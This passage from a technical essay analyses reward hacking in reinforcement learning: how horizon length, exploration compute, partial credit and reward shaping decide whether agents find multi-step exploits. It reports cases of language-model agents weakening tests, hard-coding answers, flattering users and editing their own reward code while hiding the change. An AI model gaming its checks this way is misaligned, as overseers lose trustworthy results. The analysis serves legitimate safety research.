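| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper | 91 |

The one-step agent chooses the better path by luck, because the path with the higher first reward also has the higher total. The two-step agent counts the loss of 10 on the upper path but not the reward of 100 that follows it.

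The same thing can happen with an exploit. If taking the upper path required disabling a sensor, agents with horizons of one and three steps would disable it, but an agent with a horizon of two would not. A designer who tested only M = 2 might wrongly conclude that shorter horizons were safe too. Farquhar and colleagues still expect longer horizons to make agents more capable and give them more opportunity for multi-step hacking, but they present this as a rule of thumb because the example rules out a general proof.

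Intermediate horizons also make training harder to analyse. When M is greater than 1, the reward for an action depends on what the agent does in the next few steps, and training changes that behaviour at the same time. Farquhar and colleagues describe the resulting dynamics as hard to predict, though probably less dangerous than optimizing the whole episode.

### Horizon length in language-model training

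Discounting does less to discourage an exploit when the only reward comes at the end of a task. In the two-box example, a low γ favours honesty because delivery is rewarded immediately. A coding agent is rewarded only at the end, whether it cheats or not. Suppose an honest attempt has a 20% chance of passing and an attempt with a weakened test has a 90% chance. If both take 60 turns, discounting reduces their expected rewards by the same proportion. Even if the exploit took 20 turns longer, a γ of 0.95 would only reduce its expected reward from 0.9 to the equivalent of 0.32 at turn 60, still above the honest attempt's 0.2. If the exploit were faster, discounting would increase its relative advantage.

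Most recent experiments with language-model agents vary the episode limit and measure success at intended tasks, not exploitation. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports on web agents that learned by repeatedly imitating their own successful attempts, under different limits on the number of interactions. With a limit of 20 interactions, credit was noisier and learning was slower at first, but after several rounds of training the agents began to recover and became more robust. The longer limit helped on complex sites that required exploration, such as a content management system, but made little difference on simpler tasks on a Reddit-style site. If exploits follow the same pattern, a short training run with a long limit could understate how likely they are.

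Longer tasks can weaken credit assignment even when the training method stays the same. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of short household tasks and 53.5% of long ones. The long tasks may also have been harder in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to credit assignment.

More persistence doesn't always help either. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at horizons labelled 4K to 16K on command-line tasks. The 4K agent gave up too early, and the 16K agent was the best at recovering from errors but often kept working on tasks it had already solved. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of interaction, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and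 averaged 23. In some failures on another task, the 16K agent broke a working script while trying to fix a small formatting problem in it.

Several training methods start with short horizons and lengthen them. *Thinking vs. Doing* proposes this for web agents, and *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained with time limits that increase in stages. *h1* (2025) analyses the idea by modelling tasks in which every step must be correct. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes five steps 59% of the time but twenty steps only 12%. Training on short tasks makes each step more reliable, so the agent succeeds at longer tasks often enough to learn from them.

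The same schedule could make a setup worthwhile as soon as the limit increases. Suppose two-box episodes last three steps at first, so blocking the camera can at best tie with delivery. A robot that sometimes blocks it can still learn to continue at steps 2 and 3, say with a probability of 0.95 at each. The designer then raises the limit to five steps. Even if the robot continues only half the time at each of the two new steps, blocking is now worth 0.95² + 0.95² × 0.5² ≈ 1.13. For an untrained robot, which continues half the time at all four steps, it would be worth only 0.31. The robot trained on shorter episodes therefore has a reason to prefer the exploit from the first update after the change, although a test at the end of the earlier stage would have found no episode with more reward than honest delivery.

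## Exploration compute and the exploits within reach

A long horizon lets a distant reward count towards a setup action, but an agent gets no credit for an exploit it has never tried. In REINFORCE and GRPO, each update is a sum over sampled episodes, so an exploit that appears in none of them adds nothing to the update, however large its reward would have been. Temporal-difference learning can join a setup from one episode to an exploit from another, but the agent must still have sampled both. The exploits an agent can learn therefore depend partly on exploration compute, the compute used to generate training episodes.

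### Counting the possible plans

An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10 one-step plans and 10⁵ = 100,000 five-step plans. A designer would have to inspect 10,000 times as many five-step plans as one-step plans to cover them all, which is a good reason to expect longer exploits to surprise designers.

The number of possible exploits grows with sequence length, but that doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to find a long one. The number of honest sequences grows just as fast, and adding sequences doesn't make any one of them more likely. If the agent chooses uniformly at random from ten actions at each step, any given five-step sequence is 10,000 times less likely than any given single action.

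The agent's chance of finding some exploit is the combined probability of all the sequences that work. If only one five-step sequence is an exploit, a random agent finds it once in 100,000 episodes on average. If 100 five-step sequences are exploits, it finds one once in 1,000 episodes on average. A coding agent, for example, can weaken a test by deleting a check or choosing easier inputs, and every version may lead to the same reward. A long exploit with many versions can therefore be easier to find than a shorter one with a single version.

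### The odds of finding a long exploit

Suppose an exploit needs k particular actions, and the agent takes each with probability q once it has taken the ones before. One episode contains the whole exploit with probability qᵏ, and N independent episodes contain it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − qᵏ)ᴺ.

With q = 0.1 and k = 5, the exploit appears once in 100,000 episodes on average. A run of 1,000 episodes finds it about 1% of the time, and a run of 100,000 finds it about 63% of the time. A run needs about 300,000 episodes to find it 95% of the time.

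The longest exploit that the agent can expect to complete once in N episodes has

k = log N / log(1/q)

steps. Multiplying N by ten adds one step at q = 0.1 and about 3.3 steps at q = 0.5.

| Episodes | Reachable length at q = 0.1 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 steps | 10 steps | 66 steps |
| 100,000 | 5 steps | 17 steps | 109 steps |
| 10 million | 7 steps | 23 steps | 153 steps |

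Under blind search, extra compute only slowly increases the length of the exploits an agent can find. The probability of each step, q, matters far more. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a single-action exploit twice as frequent and a five-step exploit 32 times as frequent. The formula assumes that every episode uses the same amount of compute. If compute per episode is instead proportional to the number of steps, going from five steps to six at q = 0.1 takes 12 times the compute rather than ten.

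One success is rarely enough for training to adopt an exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems that other language models graded. The graders sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. Each kind of worthless answer that the model adopted had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. At a rate of one success in 100,000 episodes, earning 234 rewards would take over 23 million episodes. A real run would need fewer, because the rate rises once training starts to reinforce the exploit.

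### What a pretrained model brings

A language model explores using what it has learned from text about how programs and tests work, and it can write down a plan before acting on it. The first step of an exploit may then be unlikely, while the later steps are very likely once the first is taken. If the first of five steps has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has a probability of 0.9, the exploit appears about once in 15 episodes, compared with once in 100,000 if every step had a probability of 0.1.

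But a model may be able to exploit a task and still rarely do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS would produce far more of them during training on ordinary prompts.

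Lyu and colleagues faced the same obstacle. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their original model fitted any of the 14 worthless patterns they studied, and models trained without extra help did not exploit any of them in 300 training steps. The researchers therefore had to plant the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data to study how exploits compete.

### Combination locks

The worst case for exploration is the combination lock problem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version with two actions. At each of L steps, the good action moves the agent along a chain, and the bad action sends it to a dead end. Only the good action at the last step earns a reward. An agent that picks at random opens the lock once in 2ᴸ episodes on average, or about once in a million when L is 20. Every failed attempt earns 0, so the agent can't tell from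 the rewards whether it made its mistake at step 2 or step 19.

An agent that also uses what it observes can do much better. If it can see where it is and remembers which actions led to the dead end, it opens a 20-step lock after at most 20 failures, one for each step. The algorithm UCB-VI applies a similar idea to environments with random outcomes. It adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely taken and passes the bonus backward like a reward, so the agent heads for places it hasn't explored. The reward the agent loses while learning grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, whereas with random exploration the loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

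*PC-PG* (2020) reports tests on a harder lock, where a random agent has a 10⁻ᴸ chance of reaching the high reward. The agent receives a penalty of 1/L for each correct step and no penalty for falling into a dead end. PPO solved the lock only for L = 2, because on longer locks it learned to enter the dead ends to avoid the penalties. PPO with an exploration bonus succeeded about half the time.

The two-box exploit contains a similar trap, since the agent must give up a guaranteed reward of 1 to block the camera. An exploration bonus can help an agent get past such a trap whether the reward beyond it is legitimate or comes from an exploit.

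### The effective horizon

Most tasks are easier to explore than a combination lock. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure of how much easier. They define it using a simple search procedure:

1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
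3. Choose the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next step and repeat.

With A actions per step and T steps per episode, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience, or T²A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest k + log_A m that gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, any method needs experience that grows like Aᵀ, so the effective horizon replaces the episode length T in the exponent.

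The effective horizon is about as long as the episode when only one exact sequence earns a reward, because random continuations almost never succeed. It is short when each correct action adds 1 to the return, even if the agent receives the whole sum at the end, because a partly correct attempt still scores better than a wrong one. The difficulty of finding an exploit therefore depends on whether partial versions of it score better than the alternatives, which is why intermediate rewards affect that difficulty so much. A long delay before the reward doesn't alone make an exploit hard to find.

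A search three steps deep is enough to find the two-box exploit. Blocking the camera and continuing twice earns 1, and acting randomly from there earns another 0.25 on average, for a total of 1.25, which beats honest delivery. With a search of one or two steps, blocking appears to be worth only 0.31 or 0.63, respectively, so the robot delivers honestly.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments, including short versions of Atari games. Their estimate had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. In 104 of the environments, the simplest version of the search was enough, because the actions that looked best under random play were also the best overall. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51.

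The effective horizon also accounts for pretraining. In 82 of the environments, the researchers started PPO from a policy trained on human data or on a similar task. When they calculated the effective horizon using continuations from that policy instead of random play, it predicted how the amount of experience needed would change. Pretraining can shorten an exploit's effective horizon in the same way if the pretrained policy tends to finish the exploit once it has begun.

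Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the environment's states and rewards. The theory covers only deterministic environments and doesn't account for generalization from one state to similar ones. For a language-model agent, the theory explains why some exploits are easier to find than others, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how hard a given exploit is to find.

### More rollouts, prompt order and the starting rate

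*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on when language models start to hack. It covers 325 training runs and over 19.3 million rollouts, in which two Qwen3 models were trained with GRPO on programming problems. In most runs, a model could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader ran. In the others, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

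Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt, which ranged from 16 to 64, made the onset earlier. This may be because larger groups are more likely to contain a hack. If a hack has a probability of 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 6.2% of the time. However, a training step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many attempts as a step with 16, so an earlier onset in training steps doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer attempts to learn the hack.

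The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Starting with easy problems, a common way to help a model learn, led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come late in training, when the model has already discovered the hack and correct solutions are too rare to compete with it. They also built a simulator that predicts how often a model will hack as training proceeds, and used it to choose four other orders. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four standard ones.

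A model's hacking rate before training didn't determine the onset. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, and some that rarely hacked at first discovered the exploit and adopted it quickly. Chance also strongly affected the onset. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs with identical settings, they were off by 23.5% on average.

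An earlier Prime Intellect study by Jessica Li, *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), found a closer link between the initial rate and the onset. A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. Each word had its own training run of up to 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
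|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" was close to 50% when training ended. The three lowest percentages match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so they are imprecise.

In other runs, the rewarded word was always "silver", and Li varied the rest of the task. The model also had to follow writing instructions, such as avoiding commas. Hacking reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never managed. Reaching 50% took 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at following the instructions.

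These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues. In the forest stories, the runs differed mainly in how often the word appeared at first, so the initial rate predicted the order well. Deng and colleagues also compared different models and training settings, which affect how quickly training builds on the first successes.

These hacks are all single-action exploits, since a rewarded word, a hard-coded answer and a home-made test function each fit in a single response. The experiments support the argument that an exploit spreads sooner when the agent samples it more often. They don't test whether more rollouts help an agent learn an exploit that takes several turns. The formula predicts that four times the rollouts would make any rare exploit about four times as likely to appear, but a five-step exploit may be so unlikely at first that it still never appears.

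### Why short exploits usually win first

An agent samples a single-action exploit far more often than a long one. With ten equally likely actions, 1,000 episodes contain about 100 instances of a given single-action exploit, but an average of 0.01 instances of a given five-step exploit. The five-step exploit would need a reward 10,000 times as large to have the same weight in the early updates.

In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent learned a short exploit early in training. Its task was to reach a target page by clicking icons on a series of simulated phone screens and then choose "complete", but it learned to choose "complete" too soon. Its reward rose rapidly while its outputs became much shorter. The researchers blame a scoring system that focused on the final turn, together with the rule that a finished task ends with "complete". The agent could choose "complete" at any time, whereas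 reaching a distant page required several correct clicks in a row. The environment had no known longer exploit, so the case shows how quickly an agent can learn a short exploit, but not that it would learn one before a longer exploit.

Lyu and colleagues studied competition between exploits. They calculated each exploit pattern's "exposure", which is the expected number of rewards it earns per training step at the start of training. Exposure equals the number of responses per step, multiplied by the probability that the model produces the pattern and by the probability that the judge accepts it. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure always took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time it took to take hold.

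A short exploit can also prevent the agent from discovering a longer one. An agent that declares the task complete on its first turn never reaches the later turns where a longer exploit would earn reward. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a short exploit that always works already earns the maximum, so a longer one cannot earn more.

### When a longer exploit takes over

A longer exploit can replace a short one if it earns more on average and the agent still tries it. Suppose the two-box robot discovers a single-action exploit worth 1.5. Blocking the camera would then earn more on average only if the robot's chance of continuing at each later step were above about 0.91, compared with 0.79 when the alternative was honest delivery. The robot would also have to keep blocking the camera often enough to become that reliable at the later steps.

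Both conditions mattered when Lyu and colleagues planted two patterns in the same model. In four runs, they made one pattern more common but had the judge accept the other more often. The common pattern took hold first every time. In three runs, the higher-reward pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the common one by step 300. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the higher-reward pattern, so the common one stayed in place. Once one exploit fills most of a GRPO group, its success rate becomes the group's average, and only a pattern with a higher success rate can gain. Each pattern took only a single response, so the runs compare exploits by frequency and reward, not by length.

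In the coding task of Farquhar and colleagues, the model learned the two-turn exploit of writing trivial tests and then a constant program, rather than the one-turn hack of listing the expected answers. The penalty on program length probably favored the two-turn exploit, because a constant takes fewer characters than a list of answers.

Removing a short exploit can also give an agent a chance to learn a longer one. In another four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and the model exploited a different pattern each time. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, however, the researchers removed the shortcut by restricting the agent mostly to clicking, and the agent made honest progress, with its reward rising gradually as it learned to navigate. What an agent learns after a shortcut is removed depends on which remaining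 strategies it samples often enough to reinforce, and a long exploit is at a disadvantage unless its first steps are already common.

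## Partial-credit rewards on the way to an exploit

A long exploit is hard to find when only its last step earns a reward. Legitimate tasks have the same problem, and designers often solve it with partial credit, which rewards progress before the agent finishes the task. Partial credit can also lead an agent to an exploit, and how it does so depends on what the designers reward.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for finding the relevant tests in a repository. Finding them is legitimate progress, but the agent also has to find the tests before it can weaken them, so the reward shortens the search for the exploit. If the agent earns a tenth of the full reward for each test that passes, it can earn that tenth by weakening a single test, and so learn the exploit piece by piece. If it earns a reward every time it runs the tests, it can collect reward by running them repeatedly, without fixing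 or weakening anything.

### Learning an exploit one step at a time

If an exploit has five steps, and the agent has a 0.1 chance of taking each one once it has taken those before, blind search finds the exploit about once in 100,000 episodes. If each step instead earns a reward, and the agent learns to take it every time before it discovers the next, each step takes about 10 episodes to find and the whole exploit takes about 50. For k steps of probability q, the number of episodes falls from 1/qᵏ to k/q, so a ten-step exploit with the same probability per step would take 100 episodes instead of 10 billion.

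| Steps that earn a reward | Episodes needed on average | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fifth | 100,000 | 10⁵ |
| The third and fifth | 1,100 | 10³ + 10² |
| The first three and the fifth | 130 | 10 + 10 + 10 + 10² |
| All five | 50 | 5 × 10 |

A single intermediate reward removes most of the difficulty. The partial credit in the row with 130 episodes could be legitimate. The first three steps might be opening the repository, finding the tests and running them, with only the last two steps specific to the exploit. A designer who checked each of the first three rewards would find nothing wrong.

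These figures assume that one success is enough to learn a step perfectly. If the agent takes each learned step only 90% of the time, the total rises from 50 episodes to about 62. Training also usually needs many more successes per step. At 234 successes per step, the lowest number in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, learning the exploit would take about 11,700 episodes with a reward at every step, compared with over 23 million without the intermediate rewards.

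The two-box exploit already includes partial credit, because the robot earns a point for the first box before the second one falls. If the robot instead received both points at step 5, blocking the camera would be worth 0.125 to an untrained robot instead of 0.31. The robot would need about an 84% chance of continuing at each step, up from 79%, for blocking to be worth more than delivery.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

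Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that a policy is optimal for the original reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward alone.

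To prove this, consider an episode that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Setting the potential of the end state to 0 leaves −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

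q′(s, a) = q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action stays the same. This also holds for episodes that never end if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then shrinks to 0 as T grows.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that the equation holds for every policy, so shaping also keeps a nearly optimal policy nearly optimal. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environments unless the designer makes further assumptions about them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterized the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

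### When the best policy is an exploit

By the theorem, potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy earns the most measured reward. If that policy is an exploit, it remains optimal, and shaping may help the agent find it.

In the two-box example, let each state's potential be the return the exploiting policy would earn from there. With no discount, the potentials before the five steps are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the potential at the end of the episode is 0.

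| Choice | Measured reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at step 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Block at step 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue at step 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue at step 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue at step 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue at step 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every step of the exploit now earns 0, and any departure from it earns less. Stopping earns −2 at steps 2 and 3, and −1 at steps 4 and 5. A learner that counts only the immediate reward therefore blocks the camera and completes all five steps. A one-step horizon no longer prevents the exploit, because the potential already includes the reward from later steps.

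The potentials don't have to be exact. A one-step learner prefers blocking whenever the potential of the state "camera blocked" is above 1, the reward for honest delivery. A designer is unlikely to choose such a potential by hand, but might train a model that produces one. For example, a model could learn to predict how often coding attempts pass from each point onward. An agent rewarded for increases in that prediction would get that reward as soon as it weakened a test, so it could learn the setup without any credit from the final result.

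A potential based on honest work has the opposite effect on a one-step learner. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's approval as a kind of reward shaping. Suppose an overseer gives the first state a potential of 1 and gives every state with a blocked camera a potential of 0, because it sees no value in them. A one-step learner earns 0 for delivering and −1 for blocking, so it delivers. A learner that counts the whole episode earns 0 for delivering and 1 for the exploit, so it still prefers the exploit, as the theorem requires.

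Shaping can also be understood as prior knowledge. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose value estimates start at the potentials. Using the exploit's values as potentials is therefore like starting a Q-learner with a table in which states with a blocked camera already have high values.

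Unlike potential-based shaping, a plain bonus for moving boxes lacks the theorem's guarantee and can make an exploit optimal when it wasn't before. With γ = 0.7, the two-box exploit returns 0.49 + 0.24 = 0.73, which is less than honest delivery returns. Suppose every action that moves a box without dropping it earns an extra 0.3, as steps 1, 2 and 4 of the exploit would. The exploit then returns about 1.34 and beats delivery.

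*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an experiment in which shaping preserved an exploit. A robot on a five-by-five grid could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The reward came from a sensor that couldn't distinguish a covered cell from a clean one. The robot explored at random and would rarely have found either way to earn reward, so Osei added a potential that rose as the robot approached the nearest dirt. This guided the robot toward cleaning but also toward the exploit, because it had to reach the dirt to do either.

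After 500 episodes, the robot had a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and had delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei did not report results for an agent without shaping, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shaping sped up the exploit. It does confirm that the theorem's guarantee doesn't protect against a flaw in the original reward. Osei then trained another robot with demonstrations of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or leaving it undelivered. That robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

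### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. According to the passage Klassen quotes, the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A lap with two steps towards the goal and two steps away gives 2 × (3 − 1) − 2 = 2, so without a time limit, enough laps give more reward than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step away, the bonuses and penalties cancel and a lap gives −4, the same as without shaping. Potential-based shaping has this effect because the potential is the same when the agent returns to the same state.

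Riding away earned nothing, but it let the bicycle earn the bonus again, so each lap contained a very short setup. The strategy worked without a larger exploit at the end of the path.

Language-model agents can find similar loops. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a reward for completing each stage of a plan, such as locating a fault or testing a repair. A language model judged some of the stages. To stop agents from satisfying the judge with empty activity, the researchers penalised repeated commands, commands with no effect and similar behaviour. The penalty could only lower a step's score, so agents couldn't gain reward from it.

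When a 30-step training run was repeated with the penalty removed, the agent issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. It printed text needlessly and kept rerunning the same read-only commands. The untrained model solved 44.0% of the software repairs in a benchmark, compared with 49.4% after training without the penalty and 56.0% after training with it. The stage rewards therefore taught the agent useful work and pointless repetition at the same time.

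### Summing step scores or taking the lowest

A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. If training rewards the sum of the scores, a long series of easy steps can earn more than an honest attempt at a hard one. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found this problem when they trained language models to solve maths problems, and proposed a method called PURE that credits the lowest score instead of the sum.

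In one example, a model wrote three steps about how to approach a problem, then a six-step solution that contained errors. With summed scores, the first step received a credit of 2.54 and the fifth −1.07. The update therefore made the opening steps more likely and most of the solution less likely, although the response failed as a whole. Models trained with summed scores learned to describe an approach without solving the problem.

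PURE gives the lowest-scoring step and every step before it that lowest score, and gives later steps 0. If the scores are 1, 1, −0.7 and 0.5, the credits are −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0. In practice, the researchers used a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight than high ones. Adding more good steps no longer raises the total, so the model can't build up a large reward from easy steps.

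Training on summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, below the 39.5% it started with. Training on the lowest score instead stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the model reached 49.3%.

But the model still began to hack the reward at step 270 when the process reward model was the only source of reward. It wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or left the response empty. The process reward model scored each step without information about whether another would follow, so it gave these responses high scores. The minimum rule could not prevent this, because a response with only safe steps has no low score. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

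These are single-action exploits, because each response is one turn. The two-box example shows how the same rule would treat a setup action. The exploit's rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so its lowest is 0, while the lowest for honest delivery is 1. The rule discourages any plan with an unrewarded step, honest or not, so it would favour delivery over blocking the camera, but it would also favour dropping one box by hand over fetching the trolley.

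### Rewarding steps only after success

A designer can also make partial credit conditional on the final result. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check facts with search tools and judge which of two long answers was better. The model earned a reward for a correct judgment, and it could earn an extra reward for choosing suitable tools only if the judgment was correct.

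When the researchers removed this condition, the model searched excessively, both in training and in later tests. They suggest that it was getting too much reward for tool use even when its judgment was wrong. When they removed the tool reward altogether, the model stopped searching and guessed instead. Doubling the weight of the conditional reward did not significantly change accuracy, so in this task the condition mattered more than the size of the reward.

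Giving partial credit only when an attempt succeeds prevents an agent from earning reward through partial credit alone, but it doesn't help when the exploit itself counts as success. Suppose a coding agent can earn 1 for passing and up to 0.5 for completing the stages of its plan. Without the condition, an honest attempt that completes every stage but fails earns 0.5, and an attempt that completes every stage and passes because of a weakened test earns 1.5. With the condition, the honest attempt earns 0 and the exploit still earns 1.5, so the exploit's advantage grows from 1 to 1.5.

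If partial credit is given only when the agent succeeds, it also no longer helps with exploration. An agent that has never succeeded receives none, so exploits and honest plans are both as hard to find as they would be by blind search. Once the agent succeeds, the extra reward reinforces the steps that led to success.

Wang and colleagues compromise by adding 0.5 for completing a stage in a successful attempt but only 0.2 in a failed one, and subtracting the same amount if the stage isn't completed. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, so a step in a failed attempt scores at most −0.8, while a step in a successful attempt scores at least 0.5 unless it triggers the penalty for empty activity. But the method also applies stage rewards to groups in which every attempt fails, where these rewards are the main difference between attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation can then magnify small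 differences, as it did for the agents that learned to predict their observations instead of doing household tasks.

### Fractions of tests passed

Partial credit is natural in coding tasks because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. Suppose an agent can pass a task only by weakening five tests. All-or-nothing scoring rewards the agent only after it has weakened all five, whereas a score based on the fraction of tests passed rises a little with each one. If the agent gets its score after every turn, weakening a test is rewarded immediately, so even a one-step learner can discover how to do it.

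Rewarding each increase in the fraction of tests passed and penalizing each decrease would stop the agent from gaining reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test, because the total reward would equal the final fraction minus the initial one. But this scheme would still reward weakening a test as much as repairing the program.

Fractional scoring also rewards honest programs that are partly correct, which could reduce the advantage of hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two kinds of scoring in a coding environment where a small language model could solve programming problems or replace the function that tested its answers. Hacking became dominant slightly later with fractional scores, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the models ended up hacking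 about as much with either kind of scoring.

The first 50 hacks received a smaller average advantage under fractional scoring, which Wong and colleagues attribute to higher rewards for the other attempts. However, partial credit lowers a lone hack's advantage only if it makes the honest attempts' rewards differ from each other. In a group of 16, a lone hack that earns 1 has an advantage of 3.87 whenever the other attempts all earn the same reward, whether that is 0 or 0.4. If five of them earn 0, five earn 0.3 and five earn 0.6, the hack's advantage falls to about 2.25.

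Replacing the test function takes a single response, so this comparison shows how partial credit for honest work competes with an exploit that already earns full reward. It doesn't test whether partial credit helps an agent build an exploit by weakening several tests.

A medical environment in the same study gave partial credit for the exploit itself. Patients asked questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was correct half the time. The model earned 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. A model that always agreed with the patient would average 0.75. When the patient was wrong, agreeing earned more on average than answering independently if the model had less than a 50% chance of being right.

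The model learned to agree with patients more often, although correct answers received higher rewards. It already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, so it didn't have to discover the exploit. Wong and colleagues describe the hacking in this environment as progressive, meaning that its rate rose gradually during training. The model answered each question in one response and did not move from one exploit to a more complex one.

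### Moving from easy exploits to harder ones

An agent can also learn easy exploits in some tasks and then use harder ones in others. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training a language model on a curriculum, a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. The model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, then by flattering a user's work, and then by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete.

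The researchers then gave the model a task they had never trained it on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not gone through the curriculum never edited the code to raise its reward in 100,000 trials.

The curriculum made the model more likely to try the final exploit. It didn't pass reward back from that exploit to the earlier ones, because they belonged to separate tasks and the final exploit was never rewarded. At a rate of 0.14%, a group of 64 attempts would include the final exploit at least once about 8% of the time, often enough for further training to reinforce it. When the researchers retrained the model not to exploit the early tasks, it edited its reward less often but did not stop completely.

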